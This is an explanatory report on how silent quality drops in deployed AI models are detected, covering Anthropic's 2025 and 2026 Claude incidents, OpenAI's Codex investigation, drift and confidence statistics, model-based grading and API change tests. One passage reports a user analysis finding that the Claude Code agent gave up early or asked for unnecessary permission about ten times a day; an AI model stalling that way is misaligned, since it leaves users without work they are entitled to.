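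The output corruption affected how the model chose its next token. A language model gives every possible token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit. Some people who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

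The compiler bug affected the same step. Before it picks a token, the software discards all but the most probable ones, which it found with an approximate method to save time. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the single most probable token, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens highest. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing what they thought was the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the approximate method then returned completely wrong results. The failure also depended on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

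The server still completes an answer when a request is misrouted or a stray Thai word appears in the output, so all three bugs have almost no effect on the error rate.

### Why the usual tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also make spot checks and release changes to a small "canary" group of users first.

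The benchmarks missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It may write a wrong token in a program, then correct it and still get full marks. Tests that bypass the production router also can't detect misrouting. Anthropic promised to start running evaluations on "true production systems", which suggests that many of its earlier evaluations did not run on them. A test would also miss the compiler bug if it happened to use a batch size that didn't trigger it.

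A canary release works if the fault is in the new version and is common enough to show up in a small group. At 0.8% of requests, the routing error was too rare for that. It grew suddenly on August 29 because of a standard load-balancing change, not a new model, and Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect that change with the jump in complaints that day.

Spot checks have even less chance of catching a rare fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and an engineer reads 50 answers, there is a 67% chance that none of them was misrouted. The engineer would probably also find a few bad answers with ordinary causes, and would have no way to tell a misrouted one from these. Anthropic's privacy rules also made examples harder to find, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported.

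### How an average dilutes a fault

The routing error was hard to see in overall quality figures, even for an operator who grades answers. Suppose correctly routed requests succeed 90% of the time and misrouted ones 60%. Both rates are assumptions, because Anthropic has not published the real ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls from 90% to 89.76%.

To detect this, the operator grades a group of requests from before the change and an equally large group from after it. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power, meaning a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of seeing the real one. The number of graded requests needed in each group is approximately

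n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the constants for that significance and power. The table applies the formula to four cases, including the highest share of misrouted requests on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

| What the operator compares with healthy traffic | Success rate | Graded requests needed per group |
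|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.18% misrouted (peak on Bedrock) | 89.95% | about 4.9 million |
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted (from August 5) | 89.76% | about 250,000 |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted (worst hour) | 85.2% | about 740 |
| Faulty servers only | 60% | about 29 |

The number of graded requests needed grows so quickly because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the success rates. When the affected share is 20 times smaller, the drop in the average is also 20 times smaller, and the operator needs over 300 times as many graded requests.

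The last row shows the value of segmentation, which means splitting the traffic into groups and comparing them. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, it takes about 3,600 requests to find 29 misrouted ones, but the operator only has to grade those 29 and 29 healthy ones. This requires a record of which server handled each request. The server's name alone is a blind signal because it doesn't indicate answer quality, but grouping the grades by server makes them far more informative.

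In practice the operator doesn't know which group is faulty. If they compare 100 groups of servers at 5% significance, they should expect about five false alarms even if all the servers are fine. Making the threshold 100 times stricter solves this and raises the requirement only from 29 graded requests per group to about 69. That is about 6,900 in total, still far fewer than 250,000.

Segmented groups can differ for harmless reasons. Servers with a larger context window may get longer and harder requests, which would lower their success rate even if they worked perfectly. Sending the same test prompts to every group removes this difference. The operator also has to think of the right grouping. Splitting the traffic by country or subscription would have diluted the routing error almost as much as not splitting it at all.

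### Faster and worse in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, describes a different kind of failure, caused by three changes to Claude Code, the product built around the models. The models worked normally, and so did the interface that other companies' software uses to call them.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

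Latency improved in this case because the model was doing less of the work that made its answers good. Token use also fell, so users' allowances lasted longer. An operator who saw only the operational metrics would have called the change a success. Anthropic's evaluations did show a loss of quality, but the company thought the trade-off was worth it, so the problem was not only one of measurement. Many users disagreed with the company. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, but this is weak evidence that they were satisfied, because people rarely change defaults.

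On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation as a record of why the model made its previous edits. The new version was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the model's cached work on the conversation would have expired, so a shorter conversation would be cheaper and faster to reload. But the bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

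Unlike the bugs of 2025, this one left clear operational traces. Each deletion changed the conversation, so the next request no longer matched the cache and the model had to process the text again. Suppose a conversation contains 100,000 tokens of history and 2,000 new ones, and cached tokens count for a tenth as much as others towards a user's limit. With a working cache, the next turn uses the equivalent of 12,000 tokens. If the whole input misses the cache, it uses 102,000, or 8.5 times as much. Anthropic believes these misses caused separate complaints from users whose usage limits were draining faster than expected.

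The cache hit rate is normally a poor guide to the quality of answers, but it would have been informative about this fault because the same deletion caused both the cache misses and the forgetfulness. The overall rate may have moved only slightly, since the bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, but the rate for resumed sessions alone would probably have fallen sharply. Anthropic's account doesn't mention any alert on that rate, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

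The bug also got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

In the last change, on April 16, Anthropic added a length instruction to Claude Code's system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects and used a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

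A drop of this size is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 90% to 87% of tasks solved, a comparison of two runs on 500 tasks each has only about a one in three chance of detecting it. Comparing the results task by task would help, because some tasks are harder than others. Someone who runs many evaluations can also find a drop in one of them by chance, but that is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

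### What user complaints added

Users noticed both episodes before Anthropic could confirm them. The company began investigating the 2026 episode in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, concluded that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

Anthropic wrote after both episodes that the early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. This is plausible under the success rates assumed in the dilution example. If users complain about a fixed share of failed requests, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the failure rate from 10% to 10.24%, so complaints increase by only 2.4%. Misrouting 16% of requests increases complaints by 48%. This fits the pattern in 2025, when vague complaints in early August were followed by an obvious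 jump on August 29.

Sticky routing gave some users better evidence of the problem than the operator's average did. If all 20 of a user's requests go to the wrong servers, eight of them fail on average instead of two. A user on healthy servers would see eight or more failures in only about one of every 2,400 series of 20 requests. But users cannot be sure that the servers are at fault, because a run of bad answers may also mean that the tasks were hard.

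Complaints can also increase when the model hasn't changed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only the votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that rejected both answers averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose for the same voter judging the same pair. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair still won as large a share of the votes that picked a winner as it had before.

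This is fairly good evidence that people's standards rose as better models came out. Chen and colleagues tested whether harder questions or changes to the website could explain the trend, and found that the differences they measured did not explain it. However, they had no access to the text of the prompts, and they identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

The size of this drift is a problem for anyone who monitors a service through its ratings. In the worked example, the early routing error lowered the success rate by 0.24 points, about a seventh of the monthly drift in Chatbot Arena votes. The two scales are different, so this is only a rough comparison. Speed helps to separate them, because rising standards can explain a slow decline over a year but not a jump in a single day. A frozen reference model helps too. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other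 unchanged models to correct for each month's general harshness, the average upward trend in rejections fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Providers could do the same by asking users to compare the current system with an old version that they know has not changed. (Ratings that also serve to train the model have further problems.)

Complaints are most useful when they describe a distinctive symptom. A user who writes that Claude "feels dumber" could be reacting to a fault, a hard task or a bad mood. A Thai word in an answer to an English question almost never appears in a healthy system, so even a few reports of one are very strong evidence of a fault. Software can also check for this symptom, and Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

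Users also exposed incomplete repairs. An operator can't confirm that a fault is gone without an informative signal for it. Willison quotes an early notice in which Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours, until August 28, 2025, and that it had since found the same problem in Opus 4. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, the company announced on September 9 that it had resolved two issues. Three days later, it added that it had learned from user reports that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

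### Why complaints are better at detection than diagnosis

The most detailed complaint of 2026 came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning.

In these files, the average number of times the agent read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, a small news site relaying a report by The Register. Laurenzo's team also ran a script to detect when the agent gave up early or asked for unnecessary permission. It found no cases before March 8 and about ten a day afterwards. This timing fits Anthropic's reduction in reasoning effort four days earlier. The records come from one team, so a change in its work could have contributed, but they were much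 more informative about quality than latency was.

Laurenzo's explanation was less reliable. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a copy of her analysis posted by benvanik, blames a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display and that the model was reasoning as before. According to gu-log's *17,871 Thinking Blocks Later* (2026), Laurenzo had counted the reasoning in transcripts stored on users' computers, and the change had removed it from those files. She mistook a change in the format of the transcripts for a change in the model.

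Cherny's correction does not account for everything in the analysis, which describes a decline that began in February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem. But the agent had deleted most of the January logs, so the comparison with the good period relies on summaries.

Reports from different users often contradict each other, which makes diagnosis harder. In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user replied that they had seen no drop and asked which GPT-5 version the complaint was about. Both users can be right if routing is sticky or a bug affects only resumed sessions. In another thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, someone asked users to reproduce the problem and send the session identifier, which engineers can use to find out what the affected sessions have in common.

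### Similar cases at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried this on a larger scale the previous autumn. Its *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports on a week-long investigation into complaints about Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's own use of Codex and its main product metrics had shown no immediate evidence of a problem. Engineers changed the feedback command so they could trace a report to the exact hardware that produced the answer, and were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

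OpenAI found several smaller faults rather than a single large one. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI removed. A statistical model relating hardware type to how many users kept using Codex gave this finding some support. A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens also made answers switch languages mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. This fault was rare, but its strange symptom made it traceable, as with Anthropic's output corruption.

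Other complaints involved no new fault. When a conversation becomes too long, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues from there. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary, and a growing share of sessions used them. Average quality can therefore decline because people use the product differently, even if every component works as it did before. The number of summaries in a session is an operational metric that carries some information about quality.

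OpenAI also received complaints that tasks were taking much longer, although its latency figures had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. If a command hangs and the agent tries it with limits of 1, 5 and 20 minutes, the user loses 26 minutes, even though each call to the model may be as fast as ever. Measuring how long whole tasks took would have shown this.

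OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a bug that reached users on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The bug changed the settings that programs started by Codex received, so some of them fell back on other behaviour without an obvious error message. Fitch says it appeared only in released versions and only on computers with certain settings. He reported the cause on January 8, 2026, more than three months after the release, and the fix followed the next day. This is one user's account, but it links to OpenAI's public code changes.

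Less public detail is available about later cases. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, from a small news site, reports that OpenAI admitted to quality problems after launching GPT-5.5. On October 27, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into a "potential issue" with access to that model through its programming interface. The first notice gave no cause and did not specify whether answers had become worse or requests were slow or failing. Anthropic's November 2026 notice used "degraded performance" for ordinary errors, so counting such notices is a poor way to estimate how often silent failures occur.

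### How far the remedies go

After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on its production systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. Continuous evaluation directly addresses the routing error because the test prompts would go through the same router as users' prompts. But the router would also send only 0.8% of the test prompts to the wrong servers.

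Suppose Anthropic grades 10,000 test prompts a day and looks only at the overall score. It would need 25 days after the fault begins to collect the required 250,000 results, or about half that if it already knew the normal score very precisely. The routing error stayed at around 0.8% for 24 days before it grew. At that rate, about 80 test prompts would reach the wrong servers on the first day, which is more than enough to detect the fault if Anthropic groups the results by server. The remedy therefore depends on this grouping, and the postmortem does not mention whether Anthropic does it. More sensitive evaluations should help with the other two bugs if they check individual tokens as well as whether the model eventually completes the task.

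These measures could not have caught most of the 2026 faults, because they monitored the servers and the new faults were in Claude Code. They may have helped narrow the search, since Anthropic could immediately confirm that its servers were unaffected. Anthropic's second set of promises covers the product: more employees will use the exact public version, every system prompt change will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and changes that might reduce intelligence will reach users gradually after a trial period.

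Using the public version should expose more faults that internal experiments had hidden, and the evaluations address the length instruction directly. A gradual release creates two groups of users at the same time, one with the change and one without. Rising standards and news coverage would affect complaints and ratings from both groups, so a difference between them would be better evidence of a fault. None of the promises specifically covers sessions that a user resumes after a long break. Short automated tests would miss the reasoning bug again, however often they ran.

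Both sets of promises still leave a large role for users, and Anthropic asks them to keep reporting problems. User reporting works less well as people hand more tasks to agents that run unattended. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that drops in quality are obvious in interactive use, but in automated pipelines "they're silent until 3 tasks downstream". By then the person who notices may have no reason to suspect the model, and the record of the session that went wrong may be gone.

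## Can drift and confidence statistics replace checked answers?

Checking a model's answers against the right ones can expose silent failures, but the right answers often arrive late or never. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a hospital treats a patient because a model predicted a heart attack, and no heart attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or the treatment worked.

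In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in hospitals. A diagnosis can take months, and paying people to label images is often too expensive. Software that labels images automatically can fail for the same reason as the model it is meant to check. For example, earlier studies found that doctors write more negatively about obese patients, so software that reads diagnoses from doctors' notes could become less accurate when a hospital treats more obese patients.

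Many operators therefore rely on statistics that need no correct answers. Drift statistics compare a system's current inputs or outputs with earlier ones. Confidence statistics use the probabilities that a model assigns to its own answers. Both take little effort to compute, but they can stay unchanged while accuracy falls sharply.

### A drift index that stays at zero

Two kinds of drift matter here. The inputs can change, as when a spam filter starts to receive more emails with attachments. The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change (concept drift), as when a kind of email that used to be harmless becomes dangerous.

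A common measure of change in the inputs is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used for credit scores. The operator sorts cases into groups, compares each group's current share with its earlier share, and adds up the results:

PSI = sum over all groups of (current share − earlier share) × ln(current share ÷ earlier share)

Suppose half of all emails used to have attachments and now 60% do.

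| Group | Earlier share | Current share | Difference × logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With attachment | 50% | 60% | 0.10 × 0.182 | 0.018 |
| Without attachment | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Total | | | | 0.041 |

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change. The split would have to reach about 66/34 to trigger an alarm set at 0.1.

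These thresholds are rules of thumb, and they work badly for small groups and small samples. If a group grows from 1% to 3% of cases, the PSI is only 0.02, even if the model is wrong about everyone in that group. With ten groups and two samples of 100 cases each, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

The index has a more basic problem, which no threshold can fix. Suppose half of all emails have attachments, and the filter blocks those and lets the rest through. It is right about 90% of each group. Then attackers switch from attachments to links, while ordinary senders start attaching files. If the split stays at 50/50, the PSI is exactly zero even though accuracy has fallen from 90% to 10%.

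The filter's outputs haven't changed either, since it still blocks half of all emails with the same confidence as before. Inputs, outputs and confidence are therefore all blind to this fault. Complete reversals like this are rare, but the index also fails to detect smaller changes in what an input means.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A confidence statistic at least aims at the right target, which is the share of answers that are correct. The best-known method is average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It is for classifiers, meaning models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and works as follows:

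1. Run the model on cases with known answers that it did not see in training. Suppose it gets 900 out of 1,000 right.
2. Give each case a confidence score. The simplest is the highest probability that the model assigns to any answer. Another, negative entropy, also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability.
3. Find the threshold that exactly 900 of the 1,000 scores exceed, say 0.62. The 900 cases above it need not be the ones that the model got right, because only the numbers have to match.
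4. Score new cases without known answers. If 8,200 out of 10,000 exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

The threshold t is set so that the share of old examples scoring below it equals the error rate on the old data. The share of new examples scoring below t is then the estimated error rate on the new data.

An alternative is to estimate accuracy by averaging the model's confidence. This often gives too high an estimate because models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data. The table shows the average error of this method and ATC in Garg and colleagues' experiments, in percentage points of accuracy, after a standard correction for overconfidence on the old data. ATC used negative entropy as its score.

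| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews, natural changes | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same types as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, types absent from training | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, types absent from training | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC assumes that the old threshold still works on the new data, so for each percentage point of accuracy the model loses, another one percent of cases must fall below the threshold. This holds fairly well when photographs get blurry, but much less well when the data includes new types of things, such as dog breeds that were not in the training data. An error of 18 points makes the estimate nearly useless, since a model with a true accuracy of 65% could be estimated at 83%.

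ATC can also overestimate accuracy, which is the dangerous kind of error. Garg and colleagues showed that this happens with a simplified classifier when the new cases cover a narrower range of the feature that really determines the answer. In the email example, ATC would still estimate 90% because confidence doesn't change at all.

### Why no method works for every shift

Better statistics can't remove this problem. Garg and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the model, its accuracy on new data can be worked out from old labelled data and new unlabelled data only if something else fixes the probability that each possible answer is correct for a given input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible model, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original task.

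An example shows why. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are ill, and an X-ray shows a shadow in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The model calls everyone with a shadow ill. Shadows appear on 60% of the images, and the model is right 80% of the time. Next month, shadows appear on 75% of the images. At least three explanations fit:

| What happened | What stayed the same | New accuracy |
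|---|---|---|
| An outbreak raised the share of ill patients to 75% | How the illness looks | 85% |
| Other clinics started to refer patients who have shadows | What a shadow means | 78% |
| A new scanner adds false shadows to some healthy patients' images | How many patients are ill | 65% |

Statisticians call the outbreak a label shift and the referrals a covariate shift, while the faulty scanner is neither. In all three cases, the model receives the same mix of images and gives the same answers with the same confidence. The PSI is 0.10 each time, so an operator who follows the usual rule would get the same borderline alarm whether accuracy had gone up or down. Even with more images, any formula that uses only these quantities must give the same estimate for all three cases, so it must be wrong for at least two of them.

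Information from outside the data helps. If the hospital knows it has just installed a new scanner, it can suspect the worst case. It can also have doctors check some of the images. About 100 checked images would usually be enough to distinguish 65% accuracy from 78%, but not 78% from 85%.

### Alarms without harm

Researchers have tested drift detectors mostly on images. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton simulated ten kinds of shift on two collections of small images. Their best detector compared the classifier's output probabilities on new and old images, using a separate statistical test for each class. With 200 new images it detected about half of the shifts, and with 10,000 it detected 79%. It detected 54% of the large shifts from 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of the small ones.

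The tests also detected harmless shifts. They flagged a difference between the original training and test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which hardly matters to a classifier. When Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on photographs from the other, the detector flagged a shift even though accuracy had not dropped.

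Kore and colleagues found the same pattern in hospital data. They studied a classifier for 14 findings, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at three sites in Ontario before and after COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it, barely changed during the first wave. A detector that combined the images with the classifier's outputs detected the shift in the data, but with a delay.

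Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor the inputs as well as performance. This is reasonable, partly because an AUROC over a fixed list of findings can't reflect a new disease that isn't on the list. But their conclusion is not evidence that the detector can replace checked answers. A hospital that had relied on the alarm alone would have suspected a loss of accuracy that its usual measure didn't show.

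The detector's sensitivity also varied in ways that Kore and colleagues could not explain. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before it was detected. With 500 images the detector never found an increase in male patients, and even with 4,000, which a small clinic might take months to collect, the increase had to reach 40%.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) explain how a valid alarm can be irrelevant to a model's predictions. They used two chest X-ray classifiers that turn each image into 1,024 internal numbers and calculate 18 outputs as weighted sums of them. The sums depend on only 11 independent combinations of these numbers, so the numbers can change in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any output. When they shifted the numbers in such a direction, a monitor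 of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. The predictions stayed the same to more than ten decimal places.

They then applied 30 alterations, such as blur, noise and rotation, to the images themselves. The monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the monitor of the outputs in 52%. Neither statistic based on the internal numbers predicted the increase in the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes) better than guessing the average increase. The shift in the average output probability predicted it with less than half the error of that guess, but it predicted the loss in AUROC worse than guessing did.

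The choice of drift statistic therefore depends on which kind of damage the operator is worried about. The evidence is limited because the alterations were artificial and both classifiers fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set in advance. However, two other classifiers that exceeded that standard gave the same result for the harmless internal changes.

Drift detectors are more useful for deciding what to check. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then obtained correct answers only for the images it most confidently classified as new. They could then tell harmful shifts from harmless ones with 100 to 1,000 times fewer checked answers than images in the sample. Kore and colleagues similarly suggest using an alarm to trigger a proper evaluation. But an operator who checks answers only after an alarm will miss every fault the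 detector cannot detect, so they still need to check a small random sample when nothing seems wrong.

### Signals from a language model's answers

A chatbot writes free text, so there is no fixed list of answers and no single probability that an answer is correct. Its token probabilities measure how predictable each token is, given the text before it. A false date in a familiar sentence can therefore get a higher probability than a correct but unusual name. The average token probability also changes with subject and style, for example when users ask for more computer code. The recorded probabilities may also be wrong. In 2025, a fault put Thai words into Claude's answers by raising the probability of unsuitable tokens, so probabilities recorded on the same servers might have looked normal.

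Output length is easier to measure and changes quickly when answers are cut off or a new system prompt makes them shorter. It can't reveal a false answer of the usual length.

The refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, is closer to something users care about, but it depends on what users ask as well as on how the model behaves. Suppose 2% of requests break the rules and the model refuses all of them, along with 1% of legitimate requests. The refusal rate is then 2.98%. If the share of rule-breaking requests doubles to 4%, the refusal rate rises to 4.96%, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. If the model instead starts to refuse 3% of legitimate requests, the rate rises to 4.94%. An operator who sees only the refusal rate can't tell which change occurred.

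An operator can detect changes in the model or the software around it by sending the same few hundred test prompts to the production system every day. Because the prompts don't change, a lasting change in the answers must come from the model or that software. The operator has to work out the correct answers only once, except for questions whose answers change over time. This removes the wait for correct answers to the test prompts, but not to other prompts.

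Test prompts miss changes in how people use the system. For example, a daily test with short prompts would have missed the decline in OpenAI's Codex that longer conversations caused. Accuracy on today's real requests depends on both the system and how people use it, so someone still has to judge real answers.

### Grading by another model

Many companies give that job to a second language model, which reads an answer and passes or fails it. This is fast enough to cover thousands of answers a day. The grader makes mistakes, though, so its pass rate is not the accuracy:

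pass rate = accuracy × share of correct answers passed + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers passed

Suppose the grader passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 90% of the answers are correct, the pass rate is 87.5%. If accuracy falls to 80%, the pass rate falls to 80%, so a 10-point drop in accuracy appears as a 7.5-point drop in the pass rate. An operator who knows the grader's error rates can calculate the accuracy by subtracting 0.20 from the pass rate and dividing the result by 0.75.

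The correction works only while the grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose the 10-point drop happened because users started asking about a subject on which the grader is also weak, and the grader now passes 40% of wrong answers. The pass rate is then 84% and the corrected estimate is 85%, which hides about half of the real drop. Such shared weaknesses are probably common, because models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes. If the grader is a rented model, its provider may also change it without notice, which can shift the pass rate even when the quality of the answers hasn't changed.

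Predicting errors case by case can be hard even for a model built to do it. Badea and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how wrong their X-ray classifiers would be on each image, but it explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error. They describe it as a weak predictor trained on little data, so the result should not count against better predictors.

People can check a random sample of the answers that the grader has marked, and use the difference between their marks and the grader's to correct the overall pass rate. This is reliable even if the grader's error rates change, provided that the sample is recent. With the original error rates and an accuracy of 90%, the correlation between the grades and the truth is 0.68. The square of this correlation, 46%, is the largest share of human checks that the grader can replace without losing precision, even if it grades an unlimited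 number of answers. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question in the field.

### Detecting a changed model behind an interface

Many developers rent a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts to someone else's servers. The provider may replace the model, fine-tune it (train it further), or quantize it (store its numbers less precisely to save money). The model name in the response isn't independent evidence of which model is running, because the provider supplies it. A developer can compare answers to look for changes.

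Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question about whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then compares every pair of answers to the same prompt. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is

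distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the API's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sources at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6 (before rescaling). If the API serves the same model, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. To check whether a distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time.

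With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. A positive result was therefore about 15 times as likely from a modified model as from an unmodified one. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization, which halves the usual precision. It nearly always detected a switch to a completely different model, except between some versions of Meta's Llama models, where it succeeded about three times in four.

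In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models across nine providers, for a total of 31 endpoints. Using a stricter false alarm rate of 1%, they flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. One Perplexity endpoint was as far from the genuine Llama model as GPT-3.5 was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, a provider that passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say they did not share the results with any provider before publication.

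A measured difference between two endpoints does not always mean a loss of quality. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some of the largest distances were between endpoints that both failed almost every problem, but in different ways.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Running this test every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test that sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests because other users' requests in the same batch affect the calculation. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests and compares the averages before and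 after a possible change.

On 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, this test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time. The figure was 67% for Gao and colleagues' test, which was not built for changes this small, and 88% for a set of 100 algebra questions. The difference between this test and the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but this test is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1 prices, sampling once an hour would cost $0.14 a year for this test, which uses the letter "x", compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for the algebra questions.

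Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They detected nine changes across the 14 endpoints of one provider, Fireworks, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year. They detected 11 across the 71 endpoints of another, Chutes, or 0.8 per endpoint per year. The test can't distinguish a new model from a new graphics processor or a software update, and it can detect the effect of a single fine-tuning step. Many of its alarms may therefore come from changes that no user would notice.

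Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, return log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes without them, using prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. When it is close to zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so a small change to the model usually has no visible effect on the output. But if two tokens are tied, a small change can break the tie and visibly alter the output.

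A model calculates a score for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score ÷ temperature). Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.9%. If the scores had initially differed by 1, the same update would have no visible effect at these low temperatures.

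The researchers find such prompts by sending many random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. Three attempts have a 75% chance of revealing an exact tie between two tokens. The search took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints they tried, and monitoring then cost about a thirtieth as much as with earlier methods that use only the output. They tested the approach on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

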